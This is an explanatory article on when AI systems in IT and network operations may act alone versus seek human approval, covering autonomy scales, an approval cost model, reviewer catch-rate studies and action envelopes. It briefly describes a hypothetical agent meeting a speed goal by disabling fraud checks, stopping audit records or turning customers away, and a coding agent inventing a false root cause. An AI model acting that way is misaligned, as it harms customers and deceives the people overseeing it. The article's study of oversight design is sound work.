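# Advisory and closed-loop AI in IT and network operations: when a system should recommend and when it may act alone

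## What separates advice from a closed loop?

IT and network operations is the work of keeping computer services and networks running by monitoring them, finding and repairing faults, and making changes. Engineers do much of this work using monitoring screens and runbooks, which are written or scripted procedures for known kinds of fault. AIOps, a contraction of "AI" and "operations", is the use of statistics, machine learning or language models to support or automate that work.

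An advisory AIOps system offers a diagnosis or proposes an action, and leaves both the decision and the execution to a person. A closed-loop system observes, decides, acts and checks the result without a new human decision each time. The main difference is whether the system may use write authority, meaning permission to change the state of a live system, without human approval. This is separate from how intelligent the system is, since a system can be excellent at diagnosis and have no write authority, while some very simple programs use it routinely.

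### One incident, from alert to recovery

An incident is a period in which a service misses, or is at risk of missing, the standard set for it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI in IT operations, gives the example of a company that puts out a new release of its payment service. The release keeps objects in a cache with no size limit, so memory fills up, and the program stalls more and more often while it looks for memory to free. Payment calls slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the added traffic slows everything further. Eventually the delay breaks the service-level objective (SLO), the target for speed or availability that the service has to meet.

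In the survey's vocabulary, the alert is a symptom, the abandoned orders are the impact, and the release is the cause. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause practically, as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on. This condition need not be the first event or the component whose readings look worst.

The distinction matters because the two obvious remedies, a restart and a rollback, have different effects. A restart empties the payment service's memory and reduces the delay, but the same code is still running, so the memory fills again. The restart is a mitigation, an action that ends or reduces the harm whether or not it removes the cause. A rollback returns the service to its state before the change, which removes the leaking release from production. Even then, the incident continues until the service meets its SLO again and the queues behind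 it return to an acceptable length.

Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, divide this work into a loop of eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. In the payment incident, a monitor detects slow checkouts and raises an alert. Triage groups the related alerts into one incident and finds the team that owns it. Diagnosis traces the problem from checkout to payments, then to memory, then to the recent release. Planning means choosing between a restart, a rollback, or a restart now and a rollback once the cause is clear. A person or a policy approves the plan, the action is carried out, and somebody checks that the service has recovered. The team then records the incident so that the next leak takes less time to resolve.

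In practice the stages overlap. The first explanation may be wrong, because retries and queues can make checkout appear to be in worse condition than the payment service that is slowing it down, and monitoring often samples only some requests. Actions also change the evidence, so a quick mitigation can make the diagnosis harder. For example, a restart wipes the memory that would have shown which objects were accumulating.

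### The same incident at four levels of authority

Software can take over any of these stages. Zhao and colleagues rank systems on a scale from L0 to L4 by the strongest behaviour they perform without a new human decision. L0 covers software that scores or ranks supplied data, such as a detector that puts the payment service at the top of a list of suspected causes. From L1 upwards, the system takes part in handling the incident. The survey does not apply its payment example to the higher levels, but its definitions are concrete enough for a reader to do so.

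At L1 the system is a copilot, which may retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend. The engineer on call gives it the alert, some logs and the list of recent releases. The copilot returns a likely memory leak in the newest payment release, a similar earlier incident, and a recommendation to roll back. The engineer chooses the evidence, judges the answer and runs the rollback. Zhao and colleagues ask for citations, provenance and stated uncertainty at this level, which makes sense because the engineer has little else to judge the advice by.

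An L2 system is an investigative agent, meaning a language-model system that pursues a goal by choosing tools and observations step by step. It retrieves logs itself and has read-only access. After the alert, it pulls records of individual requests, finds that the time is spent on payment calls, queries the memory readings, and compares when memory use began to grow with the deployment record. If two explanations still fit, it can take another measurement or stop and pass the case to a person. People approve its conclusions and make every change. The minimum safeguards are read tools with defined inputs, a query budget, an audit trail, and a stopping rule. Moving from L1 to L2 can greatly increase capability without adding write authority.

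Supervised operation, L3, is the first level at which the system can change the service. It may prepare a bounded action and execute it once a person has explicitly approved it. For the payment incident, it drafts a rollback that specifies the service, the earlier version to restore, and what will change. The draft then waits at an approval gate, where a person accepts or rejects the proposed action. Once the engineer accepts, the system carries out the rollback. The survey requires checks before the action, a preview, approval, and a way to undo the change.

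At L4, the bounded closed loop, the system may detect and investigate problems and execute reversible actions that people have approved in advance. Suppose the payment team has decided that the system may roll back any release less than a day old. At 3 a.m. it rolls one back, starting with a canary, a trial on a small part of the payment system. The canary limits the blast radius, which is how much a faulty change can affect. If the delay falls there, the system rolls back the release everywhere, and the engineer reads about it in the morning. People define the policy and review the exceptions. According to the survey, L4 should also have checks on the result, a kill switch, and an action envelope. The envelope is the fixed set of actions, targets, limits and conditions within which the system may act alone. A team that is not yet ready to grant this autonomy can run the system in shadow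 mode, where it records what it would have done while people do the work.

So people still decide at L4, but they do it when they write the policy, before anyone knows which release will leak. If the payment team had pre-approved only restarts, the loop would restart the service whenever memory filled up. Each restart would reduce the delay and pass the check on the result, so the leaking release could stay in production for weeks.

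Zhao and colleagues separate capability from authority in their notation. At each step *t*, the agent makes a decision *d*ₜ based on its candidate causes, the evidence so far, the dependency map, its stored knowledge, its tools and its permissions. The decision may be to query, test, act, escalate or stop. Any action *a*ₜ must belong to *A*ₜ, the set of actions permitted without a new human decision. Better evidence or a better model can improve the agent's choice of *d*ₜ but cannot expand *A*ₜ.

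### Loops without AI, and AI without a loop

A closed loop therefore need not contain any AI. Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running services, has controllers that continuously return a service to the state its owners have declared, and autoscalers that add or remove running copies without anyone approving each change. In the payment incident, an autoscaler that tracks traffic would react to the retries by starting more copies of the payment service, all running the leaking release. That might give operators more time. The loop is complete, with observation, decision and action, but it includes no diagnosis.

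*Cross-Industry Autonomous Networks* (2019), from TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, allows a closed loop to follow predetermined rules or use AI to decide on its next action. AI without a closed loop is common in research. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, only two had write authority, meaning permission to make changes. The researchers also do not count model size, fluent language or the number of cooperating agents towards a higher level of autonomy.

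The ambition to close the whole loop is older than language models. In 2003 Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM described autonomic computing, in which computer systems would manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. It centres on a cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, with a shared store of knowledge. These steps correspond closely to the stages of the payment incident, except that the cycle has no separate step for approval.

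Research then advanced unevenly around that cycle. Eshun and colleagues note that AIOps work concentrated on the early stages of spotting anomalies, correlating events and predicting failures. According to Zhao and colleagues, early methods turned measurements and logs into anomaly scores and left the engineer to connect them. Later methods took account of which service calls which and became better at separating an initiating fault from its effects, but most still put every incident through the same fixed sequence of steps. An agent can instead choose its next query based on the result of the last one. Zhao and colleagues treat this as an extension of the autonomic cycle, and they expect older components such as statistical detectors, policy engines and validators to remain necessary inside it. Language models have mostly strengthened the analysis, and the people who run the service still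 have to grant permission to execute.

### The telecom industry's levels

Telecom operators measure autonomy on a different scale, which TM Forum modelled on the levels of driving automation. The scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and divides the work into five tasks. One of them, "intent", means setting the goal without prescribing how to reach it. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) assigns the tasks as follows.

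| Task | Level 0: manual | Level 1: assisted | Level 2: partial | Level 3: conditional | Level 4: high | Level 5: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | People | Shared | System | System | System | System |
| Awareness | People | Shared | Shared | System | System | System |
| Analysis | People | People | Shared | Shared | System | System |
| Decision | People | People | People | Shared | System | System |
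| Intent | People | People | People | People | Shared | System |
| Where it applies | – | Selected scenarios | Selected scenarios | Selected scenarios | Selected scenarios | All scenarios |

At Level 0, the system helps with monitoring, and people carry out every dynamic task by hand. A Level 1 system executes a specific, repetitive subtask that people have preconfigured. A Level 2 system uses fixed rules to run closed loops for particular units under certain conditions. At Level 3, the system senses changes in its environment and adjusts itself within certain parts of the network, under policies that people can reprogram. Level 4 extends this across several parts of the network and adds predictive analysis and continuous learning. Level 5 covers all services throughout their life cycle, including across partners' networks.

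The definitions have changed since *Autonomous Networks* (Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the white paper that introduced the scale. It tied Level 2 to an "AI model", while the 2024 text refers to statically configured rules. The white paper also left awareness at Level 1 and analysis at Level 2 entirely to people, but both are now shared between people and systems. An operator's claim to be at Level 2 therefore meant something slightly different in 2019 from what it means today.

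The TM Forum scale and the survey's are most similar at levels 3 and 4. TM Forum describes Level 3 as machines helping people make decisions while still relying on human oversight, which is close to the survey's supervised operation at L3. At both Level 4 and L4, the system handles everything from observation to execution in selected scenarios, while people keep some control over the goals. TM Forum's Level 4 target for fault repair still includes manual review for certain faults.

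Elsewhere, comparing the two scales by level number is misleading. TM Forum's table automates execution first and analysis later, while the survey's scale starts with analysis and ends with execution. A read-only investigator, L2 in the survey, does much of the analysis and none of the execution, a combination found in no column of the table. The reverse case matters more when reading a claim of autonomy. Boasman-Patel and colleagues list repair functions that run without human intervention among the features of Level 2. The survey ranks systems by what they do without a new human decision, so a reversible repair of that kind would belong at or near L4, even though the table leaves Level 2 decisions to people. The likely explanation is that people made the decision beforehand, when they wrote the rule.

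The scales disagree because they are meant to measure different things. TM Forum distinguishes automation, which relies on predefined rules, from autonomy, in which the system makes its own decisions, and it holds that Level 4 requires AI. Zhao and colleagues focus on whether a person has to give approval.

The difference is easier to see on a parallel scale from 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks. In the fault-management section that iTecSpec's *Generic autonomous network level* reproduces, a Level 3 system can evaluate and determine the recovery action for certain faults, following control information that people specify. At Level 4, the system also generates the control information in certain scenarios. TM Forum likewise has AI generating rules at Level 4. In this respect, the telecom Level 4 goes further than the survey's L4, where people define the policy. The survey has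 no counterpart to Level 5, where the system sets its own goals everywhere. The entries marked "shared" could cover both an approval gate and a rule with occasional human overrides, because 3GPP's framework, as iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* gives it, leaves the pattern of collaboration between human and system to each scenario.

A telecom level also applies to a particular operation and rarely to a whole network. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) says that assessors choose one operation in one part of the network and score that, as shown in the bottom row of the table. The Australian operator NBN Co, working with Ericsson, earned a Level 4 validation in June 2026 for service assurance for a single service in its fixed wireless network. The system handles atmospheric ducting, a weather effect that bends radio signals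 and degrades the connection. Ericsson says it predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, and generates and applies a fix, with automatic rollback. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* reports that Digital Nasional Berhad, a Malaysian 5G network company, has a validation for three of the five categories in radio fault management and keeps human supervision. The company says those categories account for 98% of its day-to-day incidents, so a validation with a narrow scope can still cover most incidents.

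The scores deserve some caution. According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, TM Forum has found its own evaluation tool too subjective and too high-level, and is revising it. Ericsson also limits its claim of no human intervention in the NBN Co system to "the standard operational flow". Telecoms Tech News suggests asking what falls outside that flow, how often it happens, and who is on duty when it does.

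## What does human approval cost, and what does it buy?

An approval gate delays every proposed action so that a person can stop the wrong ones. Suppose the rollback in the payment incident is ready at 3 a.m., and the engineer on call needs twelve minutes to wake up, log in and read the proposal. Checkout stays slow for those twelve minutes even if the rollback is right. The approval step helps only when the proposal is wrong and the engineer notices.

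### A rule for when to ask

A simple rule compares the harm that approval prevents with the harm that waiting for it causes. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is right, *H* the harm a wrong action does, and *c* the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action. Let *D* be the harm from each minute of delay and *t* the minutes spent waiting for approval.

If the system acts alone, it does harm whenever it is wrong, so the average cost per proposal is

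(1 − *p*)*H*.

If it asks, the company pays for the delay every time. It also suffers the harm whenever the action is wrong and the reviewer misses it, so the average cost is

*Dt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*H*.

Subtracting what the two expressions have in common shows that acting alone is cheaper when

*Dt* > (1 − *p*)*cH*.

The left side is the burden of approval. The right side is the average harm that approval prevents. This is large only if wrong proposals are reasonably common, reviewers catch a good share of them, and the ones they catch would have done serious harm.

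Invented figures can illustrate the rule. If each minute of delay costs $500 and approval takes 12 minutes, approval costs $6,000. If the system is right 95% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors (*c* = 0.6), review stops a wrong action in 3% of cases. Approval is then worth its cost only if the harm *H* exceeds $200,000, because 3% of $200,000 is $6,000. If the reviewers stop reading the proposals and *c* falls to 0.1, review stops a wrong action in only 0.5% of cases, and the break-even harm rises to $1.2 million.

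Inattentive review raises the break-even point without making it any safer for the system to act alone. For an action that would do $1 million of harm if wrong, acting alone costs an average of $50,000. Asking for approval costs $26,000 if reviewers are attentive and $51,000 if they are not. With inattentive reviewers, approval is no longer worth the delay, and the company's average loss has nearly doubled. Removing the approval step would save $1,000 per proposal, while getting reviewers to read carefully again would save $25,000.

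On the same figures, the system should restart a copy of the payment service without asking, but it should ask before changing backbone routing, which determines how traffic travels over a network's main links. Suppose a needless restart costs $5,000 in failed payments. Attentive review would prevent $150 of harm on average but cost $6,000. A wrong routing change could cut off many services at once, so suppose it causes $5 million of harm. Attentive review would then prevent $150,000 of harm on average, and inattentive review $25,000, so asking is worthwhile in both cases. Inattentive review is still poor protection, because it leaves an average loss of $225,000 per proposal.

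The rule leaves out the cost of rejecting right actions, which prolongs the incident. If reviewers reject a right action with probability *r*, at a cost of *K* each time, the left side becomes *Dt* + *prK*. In the example, a 5% rejection rate and a further half hour of delay per rejection raise the break-even harm from $200,000 to about $224,000. The rule also omits the engineer's time and lost sleep, and the work of finding the right repair after rejecting a wrong one. It gives every minute of delay the same cost, although retries and queues in the payment incident make later minutes cost more. It also treats *p*, *c* and *t* as unrelated, but a confusing incident probably makes the proposal more likely to be wrong, harder to check and slower to read.

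### Horvitz's thresholds

This comparison has a well-known precedent in interface design. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated *p*(*G*|*E*), the probability that the user had the goal *G* of scheduling something, given the evidence *E* in the message. It then had to decide whether to take action *A*, opening the calendar and filling in an appointment.

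Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes: acting or not acting, when the user did or did not want the service. The expected utility of acting is

*p*(*G*|*E*)*u*(*A*,*G*) + [1 − *p*(*G*|*E*)]*u*(*A*,¬*G*),

and the expression for not acting has the same form. The two are equal at a threshold probability *p**. Solving for it gives

*p**/(1 − *p**) = [*u*(¬*A*,¬*G*) − *u*(*A*,¬*G*)] / [*u*(*A*,*G*) − *u*(¬*A*,*G*)].

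The program should act only when the odds that the user wants the action exceed the loss from an unwanted action divided by the gain from a wanted one. Horvitz then added the option of asking the user, which is usually better than acting if the user does not want the action and worse if the user does. This produces two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

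For IT operations, the probability that the user wants an action becomes *p*, the probability that the action is right. Under the approval rule, the system should act alone when *p* is above an upper threshold of 1 − *Dt*/(*cH*). For the $1 million action, that threshold is 99% with attentive reviewers and 94% with inattentive ones, so the range in which asking makes sense shrinks as review gets worse. Below the lower threshold, the system would log its suspicion without alerting anyone.

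LookOut asked people about their own wishes, which they could usually report correctly, so Horvitz could treat the reliability of their answers as part of the utility of asking. But an engineer at an approval gate has to judge a fact about a complicated system and may get it wrong, so an operations team has to estimate *c* separately.

Horvitz also let users set the thresholds directly, and pointed out that any such threshold implies a set of utilities. A rule such as "act alone above 90% confidence" does too. With the invented delay cost and attentive reviewers, a team that adopts this rule implicitly assumes that a wrong action costs $100,000.

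### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which examines the job left to people once machines run an industrial plant, gives two reasons to expect *c* to be low. It cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper problem is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good basis for choosing which of its decisions to accept, a task Bainbridge called impossible.

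Working at an approval gate is somewhat easier than watching a control panel, because the engineer has a specific proposal to review and can often check it against logs. But if 95 of every 100 proposals are right, errors are still rare. The engineer is then at risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for information and weighing it independently.

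The best recent measurements come from programmers. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made an error that the supplied checks caught, and in two it made a silent error, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

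Participants found and fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Success rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so *c* depends at least as much on the error as on the person reviewing it.

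People also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the silent error, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the error, so the gap overstates how much longer the successful reviewers spent checking. Still, it suggests that a team may have to accept a higher *t* to get a higher *c*. In the invented example, five more minutes cost $2,500, which is worth paying for the $1 million action if it raises the catch rate by more than five percentage points.

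A much larger experiment produced a lower figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

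Anthropic published these results to support a feature that replaces most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in human review looking weak. The testers were also working on somebody else's code, in an environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. An engineer responsible for a live payment service has more reason to read carefully. On the other hand, the commands were blatantly dangerous, while a wrong diagnosis in operations can look reasonable.

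The table applies these measured catch rates to the earlier example, so the dollar amounts still depend on the invented values of *D*, *t* and *p*.

| Study | What reviewers had to catch | Share caught | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent errors in code | 39% | $304,000 |
| Anthropic, early in a session | Dangerous commands | about 17% | $706,000 |
| Anthropic, all sessions | Dangerous commands | 13.6% | $882,000 |
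| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | Dangerous commands | about 5% | $2.4 million |

These amounts are based on approval always taking twelve minutes. A person already at the keyboard who approves without reading may take only a few seconds, but that approval is ineffective as a check. At night, even careless approval is likely to be slow, because most of the delay comes from reaching the engineer and getting them to a screen.

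There is less research on operations staff. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) built a read-only assistant that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes and posts its findings in the team's incident channel. They interviewed six on-call engineers at a partner company, who trusted its diagnoses but were consistently sceptical of the fixes it recommended. This is encouraging, because the fix is the part that can do damage. But six interviews can't show how often engineers would catch a bad fix, and engineers may be less sceptical when they are paged at 3 a.m. than when they are interviewed.

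*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives some idea of how experienced people save effort when overseeing agents. It draws on interviews with 17 developers who used software agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. Dissanayake and colleagues' silent errors were the kind that pass tests. The developers also did much of their oversight before the agent had produced anything, by restricting what it could do or planning the work with it. A catch rate measured at the final approval does not count the errors prevented this way.

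### Does approval become a ritual?

In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks argues that approval can become "a ritual without meaning". As systems prove reliable and alerts multiply, people come to think they seldom need to intervene, and they approve with a routine click. The article is an opinion piece with no measurements of reviewers, but its claim is testable.

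A high approval rate is weak evidence that people approve without reading. Anthropic reports that its coding agent's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% is better evidence, because the right answer in those cases was always to reject. That comparison may still exaggerate the effect of fatigue, since testers who click through quickly would also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

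Other results suggest that the habit of approving depends on what people have to review. The same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect a preference for another approach rather than the discovery of a mistake, but they show that people still exercise judgement. Plans also arrive less often than commands and give the reader more to judge. For an operations team, this favours one approval for a complete repair, with its reasons and fallback, over a dozen approvals for the commands within it.

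Attention can also recover, at least briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the difference held up after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Success also rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier code had performed. Practice and feedback may each explain part of that improvement. Many approval gates provide no feedback, so an engineer who approves a bad rollback may never learn that it caused later trouble.

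Approval does become a ritual when prompts are frequent and routine, but the evidence doesn't show that it must elsewhere. The TechRadar article concludes that people should evaluate outcomes instead of individual actions. That removes the delay, but a wrong action does its harm before anyone reviews it. This approach suits the restart much better than the routing change.

People often reply that reviewers would do better if the approval screen gave them better evidence, and network staff do want it. *A Path Toward Trusting Agentic NetOps* (2026), from the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), reports on a survey of 458 IT professionals. Only 31% completely trusted the AI tools their organisations used in network management. Asked how vendors could earn their trust, 50% wanted conclusions connected to the underlying data, 47% visualisations of the reasoning, and 45% a way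 to retrace the work by hand.

*Log-Insight* (2026) describes one attempt to provide this, a system that diagnoses incidents from logs and attaches the exact figures behind each hypothesis. For example, it may list a server address that appears in 15.3% of the error logs and in none of the logs from successful requests. According to the system's developers, engineers can check such a figure against the log database in under 30 seconds, and some used the figures to plan further investigation even when they already trusted the conclusion. Under the rule, this would raise *c* while adding only half a minute to *t*.

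But the evidence a system cites can also mislead. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) tested whether the log lines cited by another diagnostic system supported its conclusions. For one fault, a blocked name-lookup service, the system identified the right cause in all five runs but never cited the right evidence. An engineer who followed the citations would have examined the wrong object and might have rejected a correct diagnosis, while a hasty reviewer would have been reassured simply because there was a citation.

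Reviewers also have to know how to use good evidence. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had the full requirements and the code, and could run any test. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the error, and some saw evidence of the defect and misread it. A row of green ticks on an approval screen could easily have the same effect as the passing tests. For the payment rollback, a more useful screen would show evidence that could prove the diagnosis wrong: when memory use began to climb, when the release went out, and whether servers still on the old version have the same problem.

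Better screens could therefore plausibly help reviewers catch errors, but this remains unproven. Surveys and engineers' reports show that people like seeing evidence, but measuring how many errors they catch requires planting some. A team could measure its own catch rate by occasionally inserting wrong proposals into the approval queue, with execution disabled, and counting how many the reviewers approve.

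### What approval does to skill

A reviewer's *c* can also fall over the years, because people lose skills they do not use. Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring an automated process may have become an inexperienced one. People find knowledge harder to recall when they seldom use it, and they develop it properly only by acting and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack.

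The operator also needs to understand the current state of the process. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to intervene suddenly gets no such preparation. An on-call engineer who receives an unexpected approval request is in much the same position, and twelve minutes may be too short to understand what the system is doing.

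Broadcom, which sells network monitoring software, applies the argument to network teams, warning that engineers who spend their shifts clicking "Approve" will quickly lose their ability to troubleshoot, and that a junior operator who has only watched a dashboard will be unable to take over in a major outage. The company gives no data, but one participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews did say that "my coding skills are getting rusty".

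Experiments in aviation, process control and similar fields give the worry some support. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them, ranking the conditions within each experiment by how much the automation did. People tended to perform better with more automation while it was working, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. But in the nine experiments that also measured how well people did the task by hand when the automation failed, more automation tended to go with worse performance, at −0.34.

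The damage seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Among the experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. A copilot that recommends a rollback has already selected the action, even though it has no write authority, so an approval gate may protect the service without protecting the engineer's skill. A tool that presents the evidence and leaves the engineer to propose the remedy might preserve more of that skill but slow the repair.

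The −0.90 should be treated with caution because only two of the six experiments behind that comparison appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and the method counted whether differences were statistically significant, not how large they were. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using data from this body of research to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. A cloud service or a national network surely counts as complex.

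The cost of relying on people includes the money spent keeping them competent. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. Broadcom recommends regular drills outside production, in which engineers carry out failovers, reroute traffic and undo policy changes by hand. Bainbridge added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely need to intervene.

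### Where the rule breaks down

The rule depends on the true value of *p*, and a system's stated confidence may be a poor estimate of it. Confidence is calibrated if about 90% of the proposals that a system rates at 90% turn out to be right. Suppose a system reports 99% when its real success rate is 90%, and a wrong action would cost $400,000. With attentive reviewers and the earlier delay, review appears to be worth $2,400, less than the cost of asking, so the system acts alone. At the real success rate, review is worth $24,000, four times the cost of asking.

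*Causely* (2026), a benchmark by a company of that name, includes a convincing error. The testers asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for the root cause of an incident that did not exist. Codex found connection errors in the checkout logs and attributed them to another service's restart 74 minutes earlier. Both events were real, but the restart had not caused the errors. Causely sells a product meant to prevent such mistakes, which is a reason to distrust its overall scores, but the example shows how little a fluent explanation reveals about *p*.

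A team can instead estimate *p* from the system's record, for instance by running it in shadow mode and counting how often it was right. This takes many cases, because a system that is wrong 3% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 100 proposals right in a row. The team will have enough cases for common restarts within months, but may never have enough for a rare routing change.

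For long repairs, the rule for when a system may act without approval should use the chance that the whole plan is right, not the chance that each step is. Jason Lovelace of IBM, quoted in TechTarget's *Why AI in network operations requires human judgment* (2026), said that 80% accuracy is not enough for networking, and that a hallucination at the fourth or fifth step can make the seventeenth unreliable. Even if errors don't carry over between steps, a plan of twenty steps that each have a 99% chance of being right has only an 82% chance of being right throughout.

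Systems with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. Over a thousand cases, that is 96 extra reviews, or $576,000 at the invented price of $6,000 each. The second system was probably better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful, which is a separate ability from answering correctly.

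The rule also assumes that errors happen one at a time. Suppose a system is about to apply the same configuration change to 1,000 network devices, and a wrong change costs $2,000 per device. Taken separately, each change falls far below the $200,000 break-even point, so the system would make all of them without asking. But if the change is wrong for one device, it is probably wrong for all of them, and the whole batch could cost $2 million. The batch clearly needs approval when it is treated as one decision. The loss may even exceed $2 million, because devices that normally back each other up would fail together and the staff could not repair them all at once. Broadcom warns of this danger when it describes a flawed decision executed "at machine speed across the entire global footprint".

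Very large, rare losses are harder still, because *H* is an average and the record may not contain the event that accounts for most of it. Suppose 999 wrong changes in 1,000 cost $50,000 each, and the remaining one costs $500 million. The true average is about $550,000, which is high enough to require approval in the worked example. A team that had recorded 200 wrong changes would have an 82% chance of having no $500 million loss in its record. In that case, it would estimate *H* at $50,000 and let the system act alone.

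Even the correct average would be an incomplete guide, because a company that one bad change could bankrupt has reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. Approval alone would not reassure such a company much. A reviewer who catches 60% of disastrous changes lets through two in five, and the catch rates measured so far are mostly lower. The company can do more by limiting the damage any single action can cause, which caps *H* however attentive the reviewer is.

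Some failures leave no time for human approval. Bainbridge considered failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. An operator cannot work out what is happening in that time, so she held that a reliable automatic response is necessary, however much investment it requires. She concluded that if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

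## Why is a narrow task easier to check?

If a system has to act before anyone can review the action, people have to check its possible actions in advance. How thoroughly they can do this depends largely on how many different things the system might do. An operations team can study one permitted action in detail, including how it might go wrong, but not every action an agent might come up with to keep a service fast.

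### What a team can write down in advance

Suppose the payment service runs as six identical copies, and the team permits only one action, which is restarting a copy whose memory is nearly full. Before the restart, the copy's memory use must be above 90%, the other five copies must be healthy, and nobody may have restarted this copy in the past hour. The restart must also never break certain conditions, such as keeping at least five copies in service. Success might mean that the copy passes its health test within two minutes and payments meet their SLO for the next half hour.

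The fourth list covers how to undo the action, but a restart cannot be undone because it erases the contents of the memory. The team can have the system save those contents first, and can send customers to the other five copies if the sixth does not come back.

Zhao and colleagues call this kind of description an "action contract" and want programs to be able to check it. A program has to check the service itself, because a tool can report that a command succeeded when the service has not recovered.

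Suppose the team instead gives an agent a general set of tools and the goal of keeping checkout fast. The agent could restart copies or roll back the release. It could also speed up checkout by switching off fraud checks, stopping audit records, or turning away a tenth of the customers. The team cannot write preconditions for an action it has not thought of. Its list of conditions the agent must never break would have to cover everything the business might regret losing, and its speed target is a poor definition of success if the agent can meet it by turning customers away. How to undo the damage depends on which action the agent took, and some fraudulent payments cannot be recovered.

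A system is harder to check when it can combine actions. With ten permitted actions, there are ten cases to study if the system performs one and then stops, but 100,000 if it may perform any five in a row.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for network and IT operations, describes a test that can reveal an incomplete list of checks. If two configuration changes pass every check but would send some traffic along different paths, the checks do not show which change the operator wanted, and the agent should ask instead of picking a reasonable default. The usual cause is a pair of overlapping rules whose order of priority nobody stated.

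The lists for the restart may be incomplete too. They may omit, for example, that a restart during the nightly settlement run could lose a batch of payments. But the team can look for such omissions by working through the effects of one action, and each correction improves every later restart. Some checks are also useful whatever the goal is. Network engineers don't need to know why somebody proposed a change to test whether it lets a guest network reach the payroll server. Open-ended work can therefore be checked to some extent, but passing these tests shows only that a change avoids the harms somebody listed.

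### The action envelope as a formal object

Bilal and colleagues turn this into a definition of authority. With their notation slightly shortened, a system at level *k* has

*A*ₖ = (*R*ₖ, *W*ₖ, *G*ₖ),

where *R*ₖ is its set of read tools, *W*ₖ its set of write tools, and *G*ₖ the gates that every write must pass. The gates may include policy checks, conditions that must always hold, human approval, and rules for canaries and rollback. Each gate takes a proposed action, the evidence so far, the policy and the conditions, and returns "allow" or "deny". The system cannot bypass a gate, however confident it is.

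The action envelope is then the set of actions that use a tool in *W*ₖ and pass every gate in *G*ₖ. In the payment example, *R*ₖ contains the memory and health readings, *W*ₖ contains one tool that restarts one copy, and *G*ₖ contains the preconditions and the five-copy minimum. This is supervised operation if *G*ₖ also includes an engineer's approval; without that gate, the same tools and checks form a closed loop.

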